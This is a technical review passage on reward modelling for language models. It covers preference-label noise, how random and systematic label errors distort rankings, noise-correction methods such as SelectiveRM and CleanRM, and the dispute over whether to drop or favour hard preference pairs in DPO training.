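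Aouad and colleagues call $p$ a stylised measure and say that it isn't central to their analysis. Real reward models seldom see the same response twice, and they generalise through features that responses share, such as whether a calculation is correct. Aouad and colleagues' model rules out this kind of generalisation because its rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a similar third one. Their model also gives a response the same reward for every prompt it suits, whereas in *RMGAP* which of two relevant responses is better depends on the prompt. Since $p$ is the same for all prompts, the model doesn't distinguish familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. A lower $p$ for new prompts could represent prompt shift, but nobody has measured $p$ on real data.

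### Testing the law with different model sizes and noisy labels

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used a gold reward model with 70 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts, making 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. Smaller datasets kept 300 pairs per prompt but used fewer prompts, as few as two. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any $n$.

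This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest reward model, a fitted curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, one based on $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and one based on $M$ 57.1%. The first two are hard to tell apart over this range, although the larger reward models favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The fitted curves don't include $p$, so the experiment doesn't test its role.

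Aouad and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on the same pairs in the same order, and the trend was the same for each. But they fitted a separate height and slope for each size, so a good fit shows only that the curves have a similar shape. It doesn't show how much reward a small model loses, or whether the loss comes from pairs beyond its capacity.

The design limited distribution shift. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and one fixed policy wrote all the responses. No policy was trained, so the only shift was towards the fixed policy's highest-scoring responses. Recording only the peak also leaves out any decline after it.

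For the noisy run, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the gold rewards. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on these labels followed the same trend, with a slightly looser fit of about 95% to 96%. There was no noisy run with 4 billion parameters. A similar trend doesn't mean that the noise did no harm.

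This noise also does unusually little harm. A label has a 45% chance of being wrong when the two gold rewards differ by 0.2, but only a 5% chance when they differ by 3, so most errors fall on pairs where the choice matters least. The errors are independent and follow the distribution that the Bradley–Terry loss assumes, so they average out as the data grow. If annotators consistently prefer the smoother of two summaries, their errors don't average out, and more of their labels would only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

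## How noisy are preference labels, and what does the noise do?

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets range from about 1% to 48%, partly because the datasets record preferences in different ways. Independent errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores but mostly leave its rankings intact, so they do less harm than you might expect from their number. Errors that follow a pattern can reverse rankings, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix this.

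### Slips, biases, near-ties and disagreements

Researchers use "noise" for four different things. One is a slip, a random mistake such as clicking the wrong button. An annotator who saw the pair again would probably get it right, so slips average out over many labels.

A systematic bias pushes an annotator or AI judge the same way on similar pairs, so asking again will produce the same wrong label.

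In a near-tie, the two responses are about equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models scored the responses only 0.003 apart on average. Either label would be defensible, and it matters little which one is chosen.

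In a real disagreement, people want different things. For example, when asking for feedback on a poem, one user wants blunt criticism and another wants encouragement.

A single label doesn't show which of the four applies. Asking the same annotator twice exposes slips, and asking several annotators exposes disagreement. But only an outside check, such as an answer key, will expose a bias that all the annotators share.

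### The case for treating disagreement as information

Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer and 40% a thorough one. The reward margin that matches this split is 0.41, and a reward model can learn it only if the training labels include both preferences. Changing the minority's labels to match the majority's would make the data unanimous and the model far too confident.

Most datasets record one vote per pair of responses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model trained on such votes predicts how people's preferences would split between the two responses. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. On subjective prompts from unfamiliar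 datasets, the correlation was 0.25. It was about the same for pairs of near-identical responses as for other pairs, though Padmakumar and colleagues had expected it to be lower. The sample is small, and the annotators were guessing at other people's preferences.

To bring disagreement into training, they had a language model judge each training pair ten times. If $k$ of the ten judgements favour the first response, the loss demands an extra margin of $m = |k-5|/5$:

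$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

An 8–2 split gives an extra margin of 0.6 and an even split gives none. Training with this margin raised the correlation on subjective prompts from 0.57 to 0.63 and barely changed it on the others. A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the direction of the judgements, so even if all ten contradict the human label, the loss pushes hardest towards that label.

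A later paper, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), collects the strength of a preference more directly, using labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. Its version of DPO requires the stronger preference to have the larger margin. With labels derived from UltraFeedback's scores, one variant ranked test pairs about 8 points more accurately than the nearest baseline. A second variant, which used labels from a language model, improved the policy's writing but not its ranking accuracy.

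*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which annotators grade each comparison on a seven-point scale, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Its reward model learns from the data how large a margin separates one grade from the next, whereas earlier methods set these values by hand. The main version of the model had the best average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of base model and dataset. However, a single annotator's grade shows only how strongly that person prefers one response, not whether another annotator would strongly prefer the other.

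### What random flips do to margins and rankings

Suppose slips are the only noise, and every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Let $P$ be the probability that a clean label favours the first response. The first response then wins either because a clean label favours it and stays as it is, or because a clean label favours the other response and flips:

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

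Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde P$ stays on the same side of one half as $P$, so with enough labels the better response still gets most of them. But the margin is smaller, so detecting it takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 4 times as many when a quarter of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

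The margins shrink as well. These are the values for $\varepsilon = 0.25$:

| Clean margin | Clean probability | Probability with flips | Margin learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the learned margin can't exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10, however clear the preference. Because large margins shrink more than small ones, flips can even reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response A beats C by 4, B beats D by 1.5 and D beats C by 1.5, so A should score 1 higher than B. With the flipped labels, the model learns that A beats C by 1.05 and that B beats C by 1.32 (0.66 + 0.66). It therefore ranks B above A, and more labels on the same three pairs won't change that.

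Experiments largely match the algebra. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped. For UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the noise offset the models' usual overconfidence.

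Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but this overstates how well some of their models did. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, so keeping 79% of peak accuracy can mean losing most of what the model had learned. A model that peaked at 70%, for instance, would fall to about 55%. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, while every model trained on UltraFeedback kept at least 93%.

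### Working out true accuracy from agreement with noisy labels

The same algebra links a reward model's agreement with noisy test labels, $g$, to its accuracy on correct ones, $a$. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators', it agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$g = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{g-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

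With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a model that agrees with 72% of labels has a true accuracy of $0.47/0.5$, or 94%. A perfect model would agree with only 75%. This estimate depends heavily on the noise rate. The same 72% agreement would mean 87% accuracy if 20% of the labels were wrong, and 100% if 28% were.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the noise rate. Two annotators who err independently at the same rate $\varepsilon$ agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, which implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. It also cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its data. That implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups were equally reliable, or 37% for the crowd workers if the researchers were always right.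 These calculations count near-ties and real disagreements as errors.

These figures can be checked against how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a Gemma reward model trained on HH-RLHF agreed with 70.4% of that dataset's held-out labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong, and the model's errors are independent of the annotators', its true accuracy would be 91%. If 37% are wrong, even a perfect model would agree with only 63% of the labels, so a noise rate that high is possible only if the reward model has learned to predict some of the annotators' mistakes.

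### Why a varying error rate breaks both results

In practice the error rate varies from pair to pair and is usually higher on pairs that are hard to judge. This is called instance-dependent noise. The formula for flips still holds for each pair with its own rate $\varepsilon(x)$, but the order reverses wherever that rate exceeds one half, regardless of the average.

Suppose one pair in ten contains a fluent falsehood that fools 70% of annotators, and the other pairs have a 5% error rate. Only 11.5% of labels are wrong overall, but a reward model trained on them will learn to prefer fluent falsehoods.

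A moderate bias can reverse a ranking too. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) models label noise with a separate flip rate for each direction. For example, annotators who lean towards longer answers might flip 30% of labels when the shorter answer is better but only 10% when the longer one is. If 60% of clean labels would favour the shorter answer, it wins $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$, or 46%, of the noisy comparisons, so the longer answer looks better even though both flip rates are well below one half.

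Agreement with the labels also doesn't always determine a model's accuracy. Suppose half the pairs in a test set have correct labels and the other half have labels decided by a coin flip. The overall noise rate is again 25%. Any model will agree with half of the coin-flip labels, so 72% agreement overall means 94% accuracy on the correctly labelled half. On the other half, the model could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so its true accuracy on the whole test set could be anywhere from 47% to 97%.

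Robustness tests seldom cover this kind of noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to swap the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. A method that passes such a test is robust to random labelling mistakes, which are the easiest kind of noise to handle.

### Cleanlab's estimates for five datasets

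*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, to estimate the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
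| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab compares each label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that sample, and flags the label if the predictions contradict it strongly enough. A flag can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the model predicts poorly on that sample. Cleanlab can also miss errors when annotators consistently prefer fluent but false answers, because the model learns the same preference and its predictions match the wrong labels. UltraFeedback's low figure therefore shows that GPT-4's ratings are fairly predictable, but not that they are correct.

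The two high figures have another possible explanation. Pan and colleagues treat each sample as a prompt with one response. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that each pair was split into one "good" sample and one "bad" one. But a comparison shows only which response is better, so both could be excellent or both poor. A model given only one of the two will often contradict the label even if every comparison was correct, which pushes the estimate towards 50%. The three datasets with low figures all have ratings of individual responses.

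Cleanlab's estimated error rate of 39% for HH-RLHF is slightly above the 25% to 37% implied by agreement between annotators. It is also hard to reconcile with the Gemma reward model's 70.4% accuracy, because independent errors at that rate would limit even a perfect model to 61%. Cleanlab's figures are better read as measures of how hard the labels are to predict than as counts of mistakes.

### Finding wrong labels with ten reward models

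*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF in January 2024. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders, then averaged the ten margins for each pair, where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels.

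GPT-4 then relabelled the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest. If GPT-4 was usually right, most labels in the lowest group were wrong and many pairs in the middle group were near-ties.

The researchers also divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation pairs, and models trained on the next two performed at about chance. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups made those pairs useful for training.

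This is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks, because the selection is partly circular. The lowest groups contain the pairs that contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data, so a model trained on them alone will tend to learn the opposite rule. Some of those pairs may be correctly labelled exceptions, such as cases where the shorter answer was better. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models misjudge this kind of pair until they train on it. Flipping the label of such a pair would remove one of the few examples that counteract a preference for length. GPT-4's agreement with the ten models makes correct labels less likely for most of the lowest group, but GPT-4 may share the models' biases.

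A further result suggests that some errors in HH-RLHF follow a pattern. Compared with reward models trained with flipped or softened labels, those trained on the original labels were more accurate on the original validation labels but less accurate overall on GPT-4's labels, where their accuracy also fluctuated. Learning independent errors can't help a model predict new ones, so the models trained on the original labels had probably learned some of the annotators' habits. Those habits could be mistakes, or preferences that GPT-4's labels don't reflect.

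### Noise tests with graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how two kinds of noise in seven-point labels affect their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. In some runs they moved a share of the labels up or down by one grade, and in others they replaced a share with grades drawn at random. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, and the last column gives the expected share of preferences that a random grade reverses.

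| Labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random | Reversed by random grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Moving every label by one grade, with equal odds of up or down, did no measurable harm. The paper calls this systematic noise and takes the result as evidence of robustness to systematic bias, but the changes had no consistent direction. A one-grade move also can't reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slightly better response into one that is "about equal". Labels from an annotator who always favours long answers would be a much harder test.

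Accuracy fell gradually as random grades replaced more of the labels. With half the labels replaced, about a fifth of the preferences were reversed and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. The differences between neighbouring rows are less reliable than they look. On the reasoning section, for example, the model scored 80.4% with clean labels and 88.1% when every label had moved by a grade. Afsharrad and colleagues report no runs with noisy labels using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so it isn't clear how much of the robustness comes from their method.

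### SelectiveRM: leaving out inconsistent samples

Pan and colleagues' remedy, SelectiveRM, leaves out samples whose labels don't fit those of similar samples. In each training step it works as follows:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The reward model predicts a score for each sample.
3. The method matches labels with predictions, and a label can match the prediction for a different sample. The cost of a match is the distance between the two texts plus the mismatch between the label and the predicted score.
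4. It makes only the cheapest matches, up to a set share of the data, and trains the reward model on those. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, the share is 80%.

A wrong label is usually hard to match because it differs from the predictions for similar texts. SelectiveRM therefore assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. This assumption fails for two worked solutions that differ only by a minus sign, where SelectiveRM may discard the correct label because it differs from its neighbours. The method also fails when labels are consistently biased, because similar texts then share the same wrong labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise resembling a systematic pattern could defeat the method. Its dependence on Cleanlab is another problem, because it would lead the method to discard 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF.

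They tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with low estimated noise, turning the ratings into good-or-bad labels and flipping 20% of them. They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the predictions explain. SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 competing methods came close, with 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752. In a standard safety test, a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 74.5% of harmful requests when trained against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model with SelectiveRM, compared with 72.7% when trained against the one without it.

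### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A different remedy keeps every sample and changes the loss. Let $\ell(m) = -\ln\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary loss when the labelled winner leads by a margin $m$. If labels flip at a known rate $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The average of this corrected loss over possible flips equals the loss a clean label would have given. Suppose the true winner scores 1 higher than the loser and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The corrected loss is −0.19 for a correct label and 1.81 for a flipped one. Weighted 75% and 25%, these average 0.31, which is the ordinary loss for a correct label.

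The correction divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, which magnifies random variation and makes the formula useless when half the labels are wrong. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a model that can memorise single labels can keep reducing it by widening their margins. Forward correction is a safer variant that keeps $\sigma(m)$ as the model's probability and fits $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(m)$ to the noisy labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the loss on a single label is then at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, even if the label flatly contradicts the model.

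Both corrections need the right flip rate, which can't be estimated from noisy labels alone if it varies between samples. If 70% of labels favour a response, the clean figure may be 70% with no labels flipped or 90% with a quarter of them flipped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SelectiveRM, therefore uses a small set of clean labels. A second network estimates two flip rates for each sample, one for each direction, and adjusts them until the corrected labels match the pattern of clean labels on similar texts.

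They used the same three datasets but made the flip rate depend on the score that another reward model gave each sample. They kept 5% of the training labels clean. These are the $R^2$ values:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
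| Corrected loss, estimated rate for each sample | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The negative value means that predicting the average label every time would have been better. Using one noise rate for all samples achieved just over half of the full method's gain on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and about a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF, so assuming uniform noise can lose much of the benefit. On HelpSteer, replacing the corrected loss with forward correction lowered the full method's $R^2$ from 0.343 to 0.232. SelectiveRM did well for a method that uses no clean labels. Its own tests used fixed flip rates, so they had not shown that it could handle this kind of noise.

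These results concern ratings of single responses, and the paper leaves preference pairs for future work. The method also depends on where the clean labels come from. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation by the same people would remove careless mistakes, but any bias those people share would remain in the "clean" labels.

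## Are some preference pairs beyond a model's capacity?

Some preference pairs probably are beyond a model's capacity, but nobody has shown how common they are or how much harm they do. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, whose language models performed better when trained without the hardest pairs. Many of those pairs may have had wrong labels, however. Later studies reach different conclusions about whether to drop hard pairs or favour them.

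A correctly labelled pair may make a model worse if the pair is too difficult for it. The training loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the model learns an incidental feature of the wording to fit such a pair, it may then reward that feature in other responses.

In other kinds of training, hard examples may only waste time. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning problems, using reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each problem. Training on only the easier problems worked as well as training on all of them. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A preference pair, by contrast, always pushes the reward model to widen the margin between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

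### Learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty in two ways, both based on the implicit reward of a model in DPO training. A pair's learned step is the point in training after which the model reliably prefers the labelled winner:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : r_t(x,y^+) - r_t(x,y^-) > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}$$

Here $r_t$ is the implicit reward after $t$ training steps. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% probability for the labelled winner. The measure uses only held-out pairs, so it doesn't depend on when the model trained on a pair.

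Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because the model must be tested after every update. Validation loss is a measure that takes less compute. Gao and colleagues split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three losses.

To test whether difficulty is stable, researchers trained four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback. Across these 40 runs, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. For each model, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.92 or 0.93.

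This shows that some pairs are consistently harder than others, but it doesn't explain why. Every model that learns the general pattern in a dataset will rank a mislabelled pair against its label, so wrong labels would also produce a consistent order. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used a very similar measurement, the average margin that several trained models give a pair, to look for label errors.

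### Training without the hardest pairs

For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner collection from Argilla with about 7,000 pairs. They used the pairs in three ways:

- all pairs in random order, which is standard DPO
- all pairs from easy to hard
- only the easiest 50% (UltraFeedback) or 60% (Argilla), in random order

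ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the competition described earlier, then compared each policy's answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

All four models did better on both datasets without the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, including them lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

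The harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which has known label errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data, a difference that label noise would produce. The experiment also measures the quality of a policy's answers, as judged by another reward model, rather than a reward model's accuracy on new prompts. But Gao and colleagues report that the implicit reward model ranked test pairs more accurately after training without the hard pairs, which is their most direct evidence about reward models.

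### Are the hard pairs mislabelled?

To test for label noise, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained a Mistral model on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause.

The test can't support that conclusion. If a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, flipping every label leaves a share $1-q$ wrong, which is an improvement only if $q$ is above one half. The hardest 40% is about 2,800 pairs. If 30% of these were mislabelled, flipping would have raised the number of errors from 840 to 1,960. The result is therefore compatible with a noise rate of 30% among the hard pairs, or 12% of the whole dataset.

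Flipping the labels on a smaller group of pairs would have been more informative. In the *Secrets of RLHF* experiment, GPT-4 disagreed with more than half of the labels only among the pairs with the most negative margins, so flipping labels would help there but not among pairs with margins near zero.

A more targeted test gives better evidence against label noise as the explanation. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM classed as wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3. Dropping the hardest half of the data instead raised it to 27.1% and 24.9%. Label errors that ArmoRM can detect therefore explain little of the gain from dropping hard examples, though ArmoRM may miss many other errors.

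The paper also prints nine of the Argilla pairs, three from each of three levels of difficulty:

- The three easiest have correct labels and simple tasks.
- Three from around the 60th percentile, where performance starts to decline, have correct labels but need particular skills. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.
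- Of the three hardest, two have wrong labels, according to the paper. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase, and the "preferred" response adds an unrequested paragraph about the scenery of the Inside Passage.

Nine examples are too few to establish proportions, but they suggest that pairs beyond the model's capacity are mostly of medium difficulty, and that wrong labels become common among the most difficult pairs. A cut-off at 50% or 60% removes both kinds of pair.

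### Do they follow a different preference rule?

Hard pairs might also do harm because they differ from the easy ones. A model trained on easy pairs first and hard pairs last could forget what it learned earlier. Gao and colleagues tested this by filling part of each batch with pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, so that the model kept training on both kinds, but performance didn't improve.

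That is good evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't test for another kind of distribution shift. The hard pairs may favour different qualities in a response than the easy pairs and the final test do, and mixing the pairs would not remove that difference. Standard DPO already mixes all the pairs at random, and it still did worse than training on the easy pairs alone.

Some of the printed examples clearly conflict in this way. In each of the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a childlike voice full of giggles. In one of the hardest pairs, the preferred response is gushing and childlike, and the rejected response is the plain answer "Yes." Unless the prompt indicates which voice the user wants, no model of any size can learn both preferences.

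Whether the hard pairs hurt performance also depends on the test. AlpacaEval mostly measures chat quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral policy scored 30.4% after standard DPO but only 14.5% after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Adding the next tenth of the data raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored 1 to 6 points lower without the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the mathematics missing from the training data and partly to correct answers in the wrong format.

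### Larger models can use more of the data

The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from comparing model sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla data, ordered from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

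Noise alone could produce the same trend, even though all three models trained on the same labels. Each model ranked the pairs by its own validation loss, and a larger model probably ranks them more accurately. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong. A model that ranks nearly all of these last can safely train on the first 80% of the data. A weaker model will rank some of them earlier, so its performance will peak sooner.

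In a related experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on an order chosen by a 3-billion-parameter model than on its own order. This could be because the smaller model has a different capacity limit or because it is worse at spotting wrong labels. Training all three sizes on one fixed order with carefully checked labels would better separate the two explanations.

### Selective DPO

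Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, Selective DPO. It computes validation losses with six models, keeps the easiest half of the data and trains on it from easy to hard. These are its AlpacaEval results after training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% |
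| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% is in percentage points of raw win rate. Controlling for length reduces it to between 7 and 12 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They also chose to keep 50% of the data after comparing different shares on the same AlpacaEval prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

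### A method that selects the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They rank pairs by the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser, and train only on the 10% with the smallest gaps. They compute the rewards using a separate pair of 8-billion-parameter models, one from before preference training and one from after.

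Unlike most work in this dispute, the study also trained explicit reward models, which had 2 billion parameters. The table gives their RewardBench accuracy:

| Training data | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Reward models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on a random sample in all four datasets, but training on the full data worked better still in three. The paper claims that its method beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases. Its table of reward model results shows this in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), counting both overall scores and scores for each section. The method did better at choosing data for DPO, where it beat the full data on seven of eight measures.

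In RewardBench's reasoning section, however, reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than those trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets. With the RLHFlow data, for example, they scored 69.9%, compared with 75.6% for random pairs. This could be because hard reasoning pairs are beyond the capacity of a 2-billion-parameter model, but wrong labels could have the same effect.

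The argument for the method is that smaller gaps produce a stronger push on the margin, 0.50 at a gap of zero compared with 0.05 at a gap of 3. Qi and colleagues say the push is strongest at a gap of zero, but that is true only if no gap is negative, because the push is 0.95 at a gap of −3. A strong push also doesn't help if the label is wrong.

The method ranks pairs from lowest to highest by the signed gap rather than by its absolute size, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before one with a gap of 0.1. Since the loss rises as the gap falls, this puts the pairs with the highest loss first, just as a ranking by validation loss would. If the selecting model scores the rejected response above the chosen one in at least 10% of pairs, it does so in every pair the method selects.

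It is surprising that such pairs train a good reward model, because in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiment, models trained only on pairs with strongly negative margins did worse than guessing. Perhaps the selecting model's gaps are a poor guide to quality on these datasets, or the experiments didn't follow the written formula. One result suggests that the most extreme pairs are harmful. On SHP, using the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps lowered accuracy to 62.8%, even though that is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%.

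Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, but the comparison isn't fair. They limited every method to 10% of the data, whereas Selective DPO keeps half, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too little hurts performance. They also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward model uncertainty, which is not how it works.

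### Imitating the preferred response

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard pairs are useful when models are trained on them with a loss other than DPO's. It calls a pair hard when an AI judge gave the two responses similar ratings. When the researchers trained models on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, DPO did worst on the hardest pairs. They suggest that training with DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

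Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easier pairs and then trains the model simply to reproduce the preferred responses in the hardest 12% or so. They compared it with standard DPO and Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Model | Preference data | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
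| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Argilla | 2.9% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | New responses to UltraFeedback prompts | 19.5% | 3.3% | 29.5% |

The advantage of Selective DPO over standard DPO almost disappears in these tests. In the first row, its raw win rate was higher, at 30.4% against 16.8%, so longer answers may account for most of its apparent gain. The result in the last row is so poor that the training run may have failed. A competitor ran these tests with a different judge, but they still make the original gains less certain.

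MixDPO did worse than DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, with Llama 3 8B (16.6% against 20.4%). It is also sensitive to the cut-off for hard pairs. When Pang and colleagues treated about half of UltraFeedback as hard, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%.

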